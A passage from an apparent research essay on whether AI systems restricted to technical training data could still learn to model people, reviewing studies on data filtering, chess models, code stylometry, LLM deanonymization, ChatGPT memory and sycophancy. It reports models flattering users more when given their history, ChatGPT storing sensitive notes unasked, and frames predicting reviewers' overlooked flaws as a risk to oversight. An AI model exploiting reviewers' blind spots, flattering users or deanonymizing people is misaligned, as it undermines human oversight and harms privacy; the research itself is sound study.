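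Shumailov and colleagues also assume that someone deliberately explains the concept to the model. The engineer designing a footbridge does not normally explain her own psychology to her assistant. The assistant would have to work out the concept from the examples she leaves. But a file might contain an explanation written for another purpose. Guidance on footbridges may well discuss how people walk in crowds and what kinds of movement alarm them, because designers need to know this. Shumailov and colleagues point out that it is hard to foresee what a model will conclude by combining harmless pieces of knowledge. A developer would therefore have trouble deciding which parts of that guidance to remove.

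### Leftovers in filtered data

These arguments assume that the knowledge is missing from the model's weights, but filters can miss some of it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Its developers, who included Radford, had tried to remove web pages in languages other than English, but some of the English pages quoted a sentence or two of French. The developers later found only about 10 megabytes of French in some 40 gigabytes of text, yet the model could translate French at a basic level when its prompt contained examples.

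The model probably learned some French from the text that the filter missed, and the prompt brought it out. Someone who believed that the filter had worked perfectly might conclude instead that the model had learned French from the prompt. An experiment that tried to remove knowledge about people could go wrong in the same way, because technical writing is full of remarks about them. For example, an engineer thanks a colleague for spotting a mistake, or reports that the client hated the first design. If a model trained on such writing predicted reviewers well, it might have learned to do so from those remarks and not from anything it had inferred in use.

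Rathi and Radford propose filtering individual tokens, so that a developer can cut the sentence about the client and keep the rest of the report. They tested this by trying to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. An unfiltered training run could have matched the largest token-filtered model's performance on medical text with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When whole documents were removed instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both methods became more effective as the models grew.

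On two sets of medical exam questions, the largest filtered models scored around chance. Token filtering also made answers to common health questions about ten times less likely to be correct, without noticeably harming the models' performance in other subjects. These results support a weaker reading of step 4 of the argument for leakage, in which curation can greatly change the knowledge a model has at the start of a conversation, even if it cannot control what the conversation adds.

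One of Rathi and Radford's two methods has a drawback for a domain-restricted AI. The model still reads the medical tokens during training, but the training program ignores its predictions of them. Rathi and Radford note that the model may still form useful internal representations of those tokens. If a developer used this method on remarks about people, the model could learn that a client's complaint tends to precede a change in the design. It would then have practice in using information about people from its context, which the developer wanted to avoid. The other method replaces the tokens with a blank marker, which hides them completely but leaves gaps in the text.

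Removing knowledge about people from training data is a much larger job than removing a branch of medicine or biology. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise knowledge found in a small share of the documents, and less well for general tendencies such as toxic language. Findings from psychology experiments are precise and easy to locate. But people want, believe and misunderstand things in nearly every story, news report and email, so removing a tenth of the web would leave most of the evidence about people in place. A developer would do better to start with technical material and add only what the system needs. Neither team did this, and the models they trained on filtered data still had a great deal of ordinary text about people to learn from.

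### Working out a rule from examples

Most prompts contain examples of what a reviewer accepted and rejected, not a definition of her standards, so the assistant has to find the pattern. In the artificial-data experiment by Xie and colleagues, small networks trained on five concepts failed to do this when the pattern did not belong to any of them. Five concepts is very few, and more varied training might have produced a different result.

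In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues trained transformers on linear regression, predicting a number from a weighted sum of other numbers. Each task had its own hidden weights. The prompt gave some inputs with their slightly noisy outputs, and the network had to predict the output for a new input. When training included only a few tasks, the network made predictions as if every prompt came from one of them, and it failed on new tasks. Beyond a certain number of training tasks, it began to solve new ones about as well as ridge regression, a standard statistical method that does not depend on having seen the task before.

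A Bayesian learner whose prior covered only its training tasks could not have done this. The networks behaved as if their prior covered a much wider range of tasks than their training data contained. This weakens the reassuring conclusion that a system can't infer a kind of reviewer absent from its training.

Predicting a reviewer's verdict from a design's cost, weight and neatness is a similar problem. But the new tasks in this experiment differed from the old ones only in how much each number counted, and every prompt gave the relevant numbers in a fixed form. An engineering assistant would first have to discover that neatness was worth measuring. Its reviewer might also change her standards on a busy day, and a weighted sum of the design's properties would not capture that change.

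In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues gave language models a grammar, a word list and some translated sentences for translating Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. The best scores were 44.7 for translation into English and 45.8 for translation into Kalamang, on a 100-point scale that measures overlap with a correct translation. A person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0.

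A later paper, *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock et al., 2024), separated the book's grammatical explanations from its example sentences and found that nearly all of the improvement came from the examples. This suggests that the model was not learning the language by studying its rules. If the same holds when models learn about people, a record of a reviewer's past decisions could be more useful to an assistant than a chapter on the psychology of reviewing.

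The translation experiments are less informative about how a domain-restricted AI would perform. The models had already learned English and many other languages, and with them much about how nouns, verbs and word order work, so only Kalamang itself was new. For a system trained without human text, both the subject of a prompt about people and the language it was written in would be unfamiliar.

### Learning to program from text printed before 1931

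A harder test is to give a model examples of a skill that did not exist when its training data was written. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes "vintage" models trained on English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and legal cases. The largest has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens. The training data contains nothing about digital computers, except in any modern text that the filter missed.

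Levine and colleagues gave a series of vintage models a few example programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked them to write new ones. The problems came from HumanEval, a standard programming test. For comparison, they gave the same test to models of identical design trained on the web, which includes a lot of code. Each model had 100 attempts at each problem and received credit if any was correct.

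This scoring is generous, since a model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would solve a problem at least once in 100 attempts about 63% of the time. Even so, the vintage models did far worse than the modern ones. They improved slowly but steadily with more computing power in training. All of their correct programs were either a single simple line, such as one that adds two numbers, or a small change to an example in the prompt.

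In the most interesting success, the prompt contained a function that disguises a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. The model had to write the function that recovers the message, and did so by copying the first function and changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests some understanding of inverse functions. It may, but changing one character takes much less knowledge of programming than writing a function from scratch.

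The poor results may have causes other than missing knowledge. All the old text had to be transcribed from printed pages, and conventional scanning software introduces many errors. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on its output learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts, although simple corrections raised this to about 70%. The filter for modern text was also imperfect, however. The 13-billion-weight model learned some details of the Second World War and the United Nations, so its training text could have included stray passages about computing too. The simplicity of its programs suggests that any such passages did not help much.

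Other teams have built models with even earlier cutoff dates. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes *TypewriterLM*, which has about 7 billion weights. Its base version needs 1.24 bits to encode each byte of text from before its cutoff and 1.60 bits for later text, an increase of 30%. For the base version of talkie, the increase is 41%. Later text is harder for these models to predict, but much of what they learned from old text still applies to it, including grammar and most common words. Less of what a domain-restricted AI learned would apply to what people write.

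Talkie is close to the reverse of a domain-restricted AI. It learned from newspapers and legal cases, and later from etiquette manuals and letter-writing guides, so its training data contained plenty about people and almost nothing about computers. Its programming scores show how hard it can be for a model of this size to learn an unfamiliar skill from a few examples, but not whether human behaviour would be equally hard to learn for a model skilled in mathematics and engineering. Larger models might also do better, since the scores were still rising with scale.

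### Which task a human model resembles

A user model made of simple facts is closest to the open-book test when the user states those facts herself. If an engineer writes that she prefers steel, the assistant only has to find that preference in what she wrote. There is strong evidence that filtering the training data would not prevent this.

Learning what one reviewer will approve is more like the regression tasks, since the assistant has to find a pattern in examples. The evidence is less direct because the successful networks received neatly arranged numbers, while an assistant would have to extract the relevant properties from drawings and comments.

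General human psychology is more like programming in the talkie experiment, because it combines many concepts that a system has to use in situations unlike the examples in its prompt. Current evidence gives little reason to expect a model to learn it from one engineer's messages. A psychology textbook in the prompt would help more, but an assistant might then repeat the book's findings without being able to apply them, much as the translation models gained little from explanations of grammar.

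To test these comparisons, a developer could train two models of the same size, one on technical material alone and one on ordinary text as well. Both would receive tables of designs and verdicts in a format they could read. The verdicts could come first from an artificial reviewer, with arbitrary habits that ordinary text gives no clues about, and then from real people. The ordinary model's knowledge of people should give it little advantage with the artificial reviewer. If it did much better than the technical model with real people's verdicts, the difference would show how much that knowledge helped.

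The number of examples would matter as well. If the technical model needed 200 verdicts to predict a person as well as the ordinary model did after ten, curation would have delayed the system from forming a model of people but not prevented it. A developer could then limit how many verdicts the system received before clearing its context. If the technical model still predicted less accurately however many verdicts it saw, curation would have kept out knowledge that this kind of feedback could not replace.

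## Experiments on chess games and code: what finished work reveals about its maker

The moves in a chess game and the code of a sorting program carry information about the people who produced them, because other people would have chosen differently. Neither contains text about those people, unless the programmer added comments, so a filter that looks for such text would let both through. The developer of a domain-restricted AI might also regard them as ordinary technical material. Experiments on chess and code show how much these choices reveal, and whether a model learns to use the information when nobody trains it to.

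### Estimating a player's strength

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small transformers on 16 million games people had played on the website Lichess. The larger one, with 50 million weights, received each game as a string of moves in standard notation, and its only task was to predict the next character. It received neither the rules of chess nor the players' ratings, which measure their skill. After training, 99.8% of its moves were legal.

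A model can predict chess moves better if it estimates how good the player is. Suppose a position offers one good move and one tempting mistake. Strong players find the good move 80% of the time and weak players 20% of the time, and half of all players are strong. Without information about the player's strength, the best prediction gives each move a 50% chance, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. Knowing the player's strength would reduce that to 0.72 bits. The difference of 0.28 bits is the mutual information between strength and move. Mutual information is symmetric, so seeing the move also reduces uncertainty about the player's strength by 0.28 bits on average. Training improves the model's predictions, and one way to improve them is to estimate strength from the early moves of a game and use that estimate to predict the later ones.

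To look for such an estimate, Karvonen used a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an output. Using activations from between turns 25 and 35, the probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. A probe on an identical model with random weights was 69.3% accurate, so much of the information was easy to find even in an untrained model. The wide gap between the two groups also made the task easier. When Karvonen tried to predict exact ratings, the average error was 150 points with the trained model and 215 with the random one, and most players' ratings were within a range of only 350 points.

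Researchers disagree about what a probe's accuracy proves, but Karvonen also tested whether the model's estimate of player skill affects its play. He averaged the model's activations over 2,000 games between strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games between weak ones, and used the difference as a "skill vector". Subtracting this vector from the model's activations cut its win rate against a weak chess program from 69.6% to 11.9%, while adding it raised the rate only to 72.3%. But when each game began with 20 random moves, adding the vector raised the win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%.

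The likely explanation is that random moves look like bad play, so the model predicted more of the same. The probe classified 99.4% of these games as the work of weak players. This is in-context learning about a person, or at least the apparent person behind the moves, based entirely on earlier play in the same game.

People rarely play at random, so the estimate seems to respond to the quality of moves in general and not just to typical human mistakes. This conclusion is tentative because the probe could give only two answers and had not been trained on such games. If it is right, a domain-restricted AI could judge a user's competence using only its knowledge of the domain. For example, an engineering assistant that can calculate how deep a beam should be can also calculate how far an engineer's choices are from the right answer.

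A model's usual output may show little of what it has learned about individuals. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained one chess model on games by players rated no higher than 1000 and another with a limit of 1300. Both reached a rating of about 1500 when they nearly always played the move they gave the highest probability. Players make different mistakes, so the most common move in a position is often better than what any one of them would reliably play. The models' chess would look competent and rather impersonal, although they still assigned some probability to the players' mistakes.

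### Predicting a mistake while representing the better move

An AI system poses the greatest risk to people reviewing its designs when it recognises a flaw and can also predict that they will miss it. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) looked for something like this combination in Maia-2, a transformer trained to predict the moves, including mistakes, that a person of a given rating would play. Maia-2 receives a position and both players' rating categories, which range from below 1100 to 2000 and above, so unlike Karvonen's model it does not have to infer strength from play.

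Jiao and colleagues collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicted a serious mistake at the lowest rating and the best move at higher ones. With the rating set low, the model might stop representing the relevant facts about the board, such as a threat to a knight, or it might still represent them but give them less influence on the predicted move.

The evidence favours the second explanation. Jiao and colleagues trained probes for 172 facts of this kind, and their accuracy averaged about 96% at every rating. They then retrained only the model's last layer, about 8% of its weights, to choose the best move. For ratings below 1200, the model's accuracy on new positions rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. A last layer trained only on activations from the highest rating still reached 80.0% on the lowest. So when the model predicted a mistake, its activations still held most of the information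 needed to find the best move.

To check whether retraining had simply taught the model better chess, Jiao and colleagues trained a separate last layer for each type of fact and tested it on positions that involved the others. These layers usually did worse on those positions than the original layer. The researchers also amplified the internal features associated with a fact, without retraining, and accuracy at the lowest ratings rose to 42.7%. Amplifying random features raised it only to 16.3%.

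Jiao and colleagues chose positions that Maia-2 already solved at high ratings and used the correct moves to train the new layers, so the results show only that the information was available. They don't show that Maia-2 compares the best move with the mistake whenever it makes a prediction. They also don't show that it conceals anything, since its developers trained it to imitate weaker players.

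Maia-2 also fills a gap in the theoretical argument about agents. The algorithm that inferred Alice's preferences from her room treated her mistakes as random, and a system that modeled people only in that way could not predict which flaw a reviewer would overlook. Maia-2 learned to predict particular mistakes in particular positions from moves and ratings alone. An assistant trained on real engineering designs, together with the corrections other engineers later made to them, would receive similar evidence. If the data also included each designer's years of experience, that would be a rough equivalent of the ratings.

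### Recognising a chess player

Players differ in style as well as strength. In *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) tried to identify players from their moves, a task they call behavioural stylometry. Their network turns each game into a list of 512 numbers. They trained it on 63.7 million games by 16,181 people to produce similar lists for games by the same player and dissimilar lists for games by different players. To identify an unknown player, the system averages the lists from 100 of that person's games and finds the closest match among the candidates, using 100 known games from each.

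The network named the right player 98% of the time when there were 2,844 candidates. Much of this success came from memorised openings. Many players repeatedly use the same few openings, and a simple method that compared only opening moves was right 93% of the time. McIlroy-Young and colleagues therefore repeated the test using only moves from the fifteenth onwards, when players are more likely to be making new decisions. The network still identified 86% of the players, while the simple method, applied to the first few of the remaining moves, identified 24%. With 41,184 candidates, the network was right 54% of the time.

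The network recognised players whose games were not in its training data as well as those whose games were. It was also right 92.6% of the time among players rated close to 1900, which suggests it was not just sorting players by strength, although this narrower group also contained fewer candidates. It did worse with top players, having trained on amateurs, and identified only 31% of the high-ranking players it had not seen, from a pool of 2,157.

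These results show that moves contain a lot of information about who made them, and that a neural network can extract it without any human text. But McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained their network specifically to tell people apart. The more relevant question for a domain-restricted AI is whether a system trained for another purpose would also learn to do this. Karvonen's model learned to distinguish players by strength. Zhang and colleagues report that their move-predicting models also captured players' identities, but they base this on a plot of the models' internal representations, not a measured identification rate.

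### Recognising a programmer

Researchers have studied authorship for much longer in code than in chess. *Bridging Behavioral Biometrics and Source Code Stylometry* (2026), a survey, distinguishes attribution, identifying who wrote a piece of code, from verification, checking only whether a claimed author wrote it. For both, researchers look for habits that stay the same when the task changes.

Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues (2015), in *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry*, used programs from Google Code Jam, a contest whose entrants all solve the same problems, so what a program did could not identify its author. They converted each program into a syntax tree, a diagram of how its parts nest. A classifier then chose an author based on the tree, the words and the layout. Eight files per programmer, averaging 70 lines each, were enough to train it. Skilled programmers were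 easier to identify than less skilled ones, and solutions to hard problems revealed more about their authors than solutions to easy ones.

Contest programs are complete and have one author, but real projects mix many people's work. In *Git Blame Who?*, Dauber, Caliskan and colleagues (2017) applied similar methods to the short, incomplete fragments that individuals contribute to shared projects. A single fragment revealed much less about its author than a complete file, but pooling many fragments from one account made up for this.

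Both of these methods need a classifier trained on labelled work by the candidates. Choi, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *I Can Find You in Seconds!*, instead put the known samples in the prompts of two general-purpose chatbots, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Since 500 files would not fit in one prompt, they ran a knockout tournament. Each prompt contained the file to be identified and one known file from each of up to 12 programmers, and the chatbot picked the closest match in style. The winners went on to the next round, and successive rounds reduced the 500 candidates to 42, then 4, then 1.

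| Study | Material | Candidates | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caliskan-Islam and colleagues | Contest program | 250 | 98% |
| Caliskan-Islam and colleagues | Contest program | 1,600 | 93–94% |
| Dauber and colleagues | One short fragment | 106 | about 73% |
| Dauber and colleagues | Many fragments from one account | 106 | 99% |
| Choi and colleagues | One C++ file | 500 | 65–66% |
| Choi and colleagues | One Java file | 686 | 69% |

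The chatbots' scores are lower but more relevant here, because the chatbots learned in context from a single known file per person. Random guessing among 500 candidates would be right 0.2% of the time. Some of the success may have come from subject matter rather than style, because Choi and colleagues used public projects with only one contributor, and two files from the same project are likely to share names and purposes. Shared subject matter does not explain the results of a smaller test on contest programs, in which the chatbots had to say whether the same person had written the solutions to two different problems. With the best instructions, both chatbots were right about 89% of the time. GPT-3.5, an older model, was right only 54% of the time, little better than chance.

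These chatbots were trained on vast amounts of code and prose, which a domain-restricted AI would not have been. Their success shows what an ordinary assistant can infer from a file. The classifier that Caliskan-Islam and colleagues built is better evidence that the task does not require knowledge of people, because it measured features such as word frequencies and depth of nesting and had no knowledge of what a programmer is.

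### Formatting, constraints and AI-written code

Some of the evidence in code is easy to remove. In *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning* (2019), a classifier that used only layout, such as spacing and indentation, identified 27.5% of programmers. Running the code through an automatic formatter reduced this to 4.5%. But layout made up just 1% of the most informative features that Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found, while 44% came from the syntax tree, which a formatter does not change. Some evidence even survives compilation, which turns a program into instructions for a machine and discards its variable names. *When Coding Style Survives Compilation* (2015) extends attribution to compiled programs, where it is harder.

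Code reveals less about its author when the task leaves little choice in how to write it. Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025), in *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, trained seven code models to recognise 463 developers across six datasets. One dataset contained solutions to short practice problems that reward a few efficient methods. Accuracy was only 64% on its C++ solutions, which Dipongkor and colleagues attribute to developers writing much the same program. Accuracy was 94% on its C# solutions, but only four people had written any, so the language alone narrowed the search. Across the datasets, fragments shorter than 200 tokens contained too little evidence of style. Likewise, Alice's room revealed her preferences only where she could have left it in a different state.

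Real projects also contain prose. Ravich and Fire (2026), in *Stylometric Defenses Against Author Impersonation in Software Repositories*, studied 398,505 changes to the Linux operating system by 4,474 developers over 21 years. Each change comes with a short explanatory message. Their model scores how likely two changes are to have the same author. It scores a pair by one author higher than a pair by two different authors about 93% of the time, even for developers absent from its training data. On average, the messages contributed more to this result than the code did. A developer who wanted to reduce leakage could therefore start by deleting the messages, which does little harm if the assistant needs only the code.

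AI-written code has a style too. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) treats identifying which language model wrote a program as a distinct authorship problem. Language models can attribute such code without examples, and *Style, Not Self* (2026) concludes that they rely on surface cues to do so. The study tested this by removing comments, renaming variables and standardising the formatting. As AI assistants write more code, a file may reveal more about which assistant its author used and less about how she names variables. She would still decide what to request, which version to keep and what to leave untested, and these decisions could reveal more about her judgement than her variable names did. Comparing the same programmers' work with and without an assistant would show how much of their own style remains.

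### Text about people and records of what people did

By some standards, Karvonen's chess model is a domain-restricted AI. It was trained only on chess moves, and its 32-character alphabet could not encode a sentence about a person. It still formed a model of people, since it estimates a player's strength, which helps predict the player's moves. Removing text about people from training data does not remove human behaviour, because much technical data records people's decisions.

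To keep a model from learning how people differ, a developer would have to leave out human proofs, programs and designs. All of them show those differences, and learning the differences helps a model predict the work. The developer would instead need material that no person produced, such as simulations of loaded beams or proofs that one program found and another checked. People would still have chosen what to simulate and prove, but they would have made far fewer choices than the billions of moves on Lichess.

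The chess experiments do not show what a system could learn about people entirely from its context. The models' training data included variation among human players, so they had already learned which differences to look for. A system trained by self-play, meaning only on games against itself, would provide a cleaner test. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and similar games this way, and Karvonen mentions research that found familiar chess concepts inside it. A system can therefore share some concepts with people because both have studied the same game, so finding such a concept in a model does not prove that information about people leaked into it.

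Chess is a poor game for testing whether a self-play system would adapt to a human opponent. The best move against perfect play doesn't depend on who the opponent is, and a system that plays only against itself meets one kind of opponent at a time, so training gives it little reason to study the other player. A better test would use a game that rewards adapting, such as one where a player scores more by exploiting a weak opponent quickly. Researchers could train a system against many artificial opponents with different habits, fix its weights, and have it play people, letting it see the opponent's earlier moves in only half of the matches. Any difference in its results between the two halves would measure how much it had learned about people from their play.

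The result would probably depend mainly on how varied the artificial opponents were, as it did on the variety of training tasks in the experiments on small networks. A system trained on thousands of artificial habits might handle a human habit as another variation. But it might fail on mistakes that come from boredom or overconfidence if no opponent in its training had behaved that way.

### Identifying a person and understanding one

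Picking one player out of 2,844 takes about 11.5 bits of information, but those bits may be of little use for anything else. A fondness for one opening can identify a player without revealing how she would respond to a warning or a persuasive argument. Maia-2 predicts the mistakes that players at a given level tend to make, and its task doesn't require identifying individual players. For anyone who relies on people to review an AI's work, the ability to predict mistakes is more worrying than the ability to identify individuals.

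Evidence of who made something and evidence of what they tend to get wrong overlap more in chess than they usually do. Every move is a judgement that a strong program can check, so a record of someone's games is also a record of their errors. Most of what identifies a programmer, such as a preference for one kind of loop, is almost no help in predicting which faults she would miss. In the older drawings from the footbridge example, the colleague's way of naming layers might identify him, but the mistake he corrected halfway through is better evidence of what he tends to overlook. An assistant would need many such mistakes to find a pattern, and one set of drawings may contain only a few.

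Identification can still help a system understand someone, by connecting records that a developer has tried to keep separate. Suppose an assistant keeps notes on 40 past reviews, and its developer has deleted the reviewers' names to stop it profiling them. If ten of the reviews came from one engineer, and her sketches or comments have a recognisable style, the assistant could group them again and learn from ten of her verdicts instead of one. Bare yes-or-no verdicts would be much harder to group because they leave almost no room for style.

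## Studies of real users' writing, chat histories and stored memory

Besides sharing their finished work, people who use an assistant explain what they want, complain about what they got and mention things unrelated to the task. Several teams have given this kind of writing to general chat models and measured how much the models could infer about the writers. These models were trained on an enormous amount of text about people, so part of their success comes from knowledge that a domain-restricted AI would not have.

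### Personal facts in Reddit comments

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first large study of such inferences. The researchers took 5,814 comments from 520 randomly chosen Reddit profiles and asked nine language models to infer eight facts about each writer: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. In one example, a commuter complains about always having a long wait to make a "hook turn" at an intersection. The comment doesn't mention a place, but drivers make hook turns mainly in Melbourne, and GPT-4 guessed Melbourne. The researchers invented this comment to protect real users, but modelled it closely on comments in their data.

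GPT-4, the best of the nine models, was right 85.5% of the time with its first guess and 95.2% with three guesses, although three guesses make the test easy for a fact with few possible values, such as sex. Its first guesses were about 98% accurate for sex and 86% for location, but only 63% for income. Larger models did better. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 scored 51% and the largest 66%.

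The Reddit users never confirmed these facts. Staab and colleagues spent about 112 hours reading the profiles themselves, and recorded what they could infer, how certain they were and how hard each inference was. They could see which forum each comment came from and could search the web for the hardest cases, while the models saw only the comments. The 85.5% therefore measures agreement with careful readers who had extra information. If the readers and GPT-4 shared a mistaken stereotype, such as that anyone who writes about engines is a man, their shared mistake would be counted as a correct answer.

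The score also excludes any fact the readers could not work out. With eight facts about each of 520 people, there were 4,160 possible answers. The readers were reasonably certain of only 1,066, about a quarter, even though they had chosen forums likely to contain personal information. So GPT-4 could usually infer a fact when a careful human reader could, but the readers could not infer most of the facts. Its main advantage was price, since Staab and colleagues estimate that the models did the work at a hundredth of the cost and in a 240th of the time.

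GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85% on the facts rated easiest to 69% on those rated hardest, but rose to 84% at the second-hardest level. At that level, people often had to look something up, such as the home town of a local drink, but then needed little reasoning. This suggests that GPT-4 succeeded partly because it had memorised many details about the world, which a domain-restricted AI would lack. The evidence is tentative because the two hardest levels contain fewer than a hundred facts between them.

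A chatbot can also choose what evidence it gets by asking questions. Staab and colleagues simulated this with two copies of GPT-4. One acted as a friendly conversational partner with a hidden instruction to find out the user's age, sex and location, and the other played users instructed not to reveal them. The first copy guessed correctly 59.2% of the time over 224 conversations. Real people might be more guarded than a language model playing a person, or much less. An engineering assistant can learn more this way without a hidden instruction, because it has good reasons to ask who will use a bridge and who has to approve it.

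### Linking anonymous accounts to people

By 2026, models could identify who had written something as well as infer single facts about the writer. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own profiles on LinkedIn, where people post their careers under their real names. The researchers had a language model summarise each user's posts and remove names, links and account handles, then gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named the right person in 226 cases, named the wrong one in 25, and gave no name in the rest. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

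These users had not tried to hide, so they were probably easier to find than most. Lermen and colleagues also tried the method on transcripts of interviews in which an AI asked scientists about their use of AI. Anthropic had published the transcripts after removing some identifying details. The agent identified nine of the 33 scientists who had described their past research, as far as the researchers could judge by checking the matches by hand.

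For larger tests, the researchers replaced the agent with a fixed procedure. A language model extracts details that might identify the writer, such as a job, a city or a hobby. A search program then finds the most similar profiles in a large collection, and a second model compares them in detail and picks one or none. Finally, the procedure scores its confidence so that it can answer only when it is likely to be right. The results are measured by precision, the share of its answers that are correct, and recall, the share of people it could have matched who were matched correctly.

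| Task | Candidates | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Match a LinkedIn profile to a Hacker News account | about 89,000 | 45.1% |
| Match two halves of one Reddit user's comments, at least a year apart | 10,000 | about a third |
| Match one Reddit user's film comments in two sets of forums | 9,781 | 2.8% |

An older method that compared lists of attributes reached 0.1% on the first task. The film task was hard mainly because people had written little, and nearly half had mentioned only one film in both places. At 90% precision, Lermen and colleagues achieved a recall of 3.1% for people with one film in common and 48.1% for those with ten or more.

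The models may have seen some of these posts in training, which would make the task easier. Lermen and colleagues doubt that this explains the results, because recall rose when they let the same model reason for longer.

Linking an account to a name requires a web search or a collection of named profiles, and a developer could withhold both from a domain-restricted AI. Matching two halves of one person's comments requires neither, so an assistant could use the same kind of comparison to group review notes by reviewer when the names are missing. This would be easier than matching the Reddit comments, because an engineering office has dozens of reviewers rather than thousands, and recall in the Hacker News task rose as the number of candidates fell. But the assistant would not start out knowing which details are distinctive. Anyone who has read a lot of forum posts knows that a love of greenhouse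 statistics is much rarer than a love of films, while a domain-restricted AI would have to learn such frequencies from its own users.

### What ChatGPT stores about its users

Many assistants now keep some information after a conversation ends. ChatGPT's memory feature saves short notes about a user and adds them to the context of later conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied what these notes contain. Eighty regular users donated their ChatGPT records, which they obtained under European data protection law that lets people demand a copy of the data a company holds on them. The records of 65 users contained notes, 2,050 in total.

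Dash and colleagues looked for phrases such as "remember" or "add to memory" in the messages just before each note. Only 4% of the notes followed such a request, and ChatGPT created the rest without being asked. The phrases they list are all English, but 48 of the 80 donors lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain, so the true share of requested notes may be somewhat higher. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), a study of health information in ChatGPT records, searches for phrases in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu and allows for typing errors. The allowance had to be fairly strict, because a looser one counted questions like "do you remember the news?" as commands.

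About 28% of the notes contained personal data as the law defines it, and 7% contained data from the law's specially protected categories, most often health. Under OpenAI's stated policy, ChatGPT should not store such sensitive information unless the user asks. Overall, 52% of the notes recorded something about the user's state of mind, and some of these also contained personal data. Nearly three-quarters of the notes about states of mind recorded a desire (a preference, wish or goal), while emotions and beliefs were much less common. A language model classified the notes. On a sample, it agreed with human readers 93% of the time about states of mind but only 74% of the time about personal data, so the 28% figure is rough.

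These notes are a human model as defined here, and most of them took very little inference to write. Dash and colleagues had a language model compare each note with everything the user had written up to then. The model classified 77% of the notes as repeating or paraphrasing something the user had said, another 14% as following logically from it, and the rest as having weak support or none. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT noted that the user likes Nirvana, which is a reasonable guess but not what the user wrote.

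Some notes seemed unsupported only because the information came from an uploaded file. One user uploaded a document and asked for a cover letter, and ChatGPT saved the user's name, which was not in the message. Task materials can thus add information to a permanent record even when nobody mentions it in conversation. If the footbridge engineer uploaded her colleague's drawings to an assistant with a memory like this, a note about his safety margins could still be in its context months later.

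Most of the notes restate what users said, so of the evidence on real users, this carries over best to a domain-restricted AI. As in the open-book test of filtered models, an AI needs little background knowledge to find a stated fact. To store the fact, it also needs some reason to expect that the fact will be useful again, which an engineering assistant would have.

### Personality

Personality is harder to read directly from what people say about themselves, and results on it conflict. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) had models judge people's personalities from interviews, then compared those judgements with the people's own answers to a ten-item personality questionnaire. Agreement was very poor. For the tendency to find fault with others, the best model's judgements had a correlation of 0.17 with people's own answers, where 0 means no relationship and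 1 a perfect one. The best correlation for being reserved was 0.05, and for being outgoing every model's correlation was slightly below 0. The paper attributes this to people rarely displaying such traits openly unless a question draws them out.

In earlier studies, models learned more about people from interviews. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites a model built specifically to predict personality, using over three million job interview transcripts. It reached an average correlation of 0.37, which leaves about 86% of the variation between people unexplained. The paper also cites agents based on two-hour interviews with 1,052 people, which reproduced those people's responses to questions with 85% accuracy. Two-hour interviews about people's lives provide far richer evidence than most chat histories, let alone requests about beams.

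*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports that two models described participants' personalities after two weeks of conversation, and most participants called the descriptions somewhat or very accurate. These ratings are weaker evidence of accuracy than they seem, because psychologists have long known that people readily accept vague, mostly flattering descriptions of themselves, and a chatbot's description is likely to be both vague and flattering. The models did badly on the harder test of matching a questionnaire that the person had filled in separately.

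### How a history changes a model's answers

Jain and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether a model flatters a user more when it has that user's history. They recruited 38 American college students, who used a study chatbot for two weeks in place of their usual one. The students sent an average of 90 messages each, and their histories averaged about 34,000 tokens, or roughly a hundred pages. The chatbot ran on GPT 4.1 Mini, but the researchers then gave the histories to other models as well.

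To measure agreement with users, Jain and colleagues used ten stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in all ten. They rewrote the stories so that each could plausibly have come from any student, and counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not even hint that the user had done something wrong. A language model made these judgements, and it agreed with the majority of human judges in 81.5% of a sample.

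Each model answered with no history, with the student's full conversation, and with a memory profile, which was a summary of the student that a language model wrote from the conversation. The last two columns show the change in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without history | With the conversation | With a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
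| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

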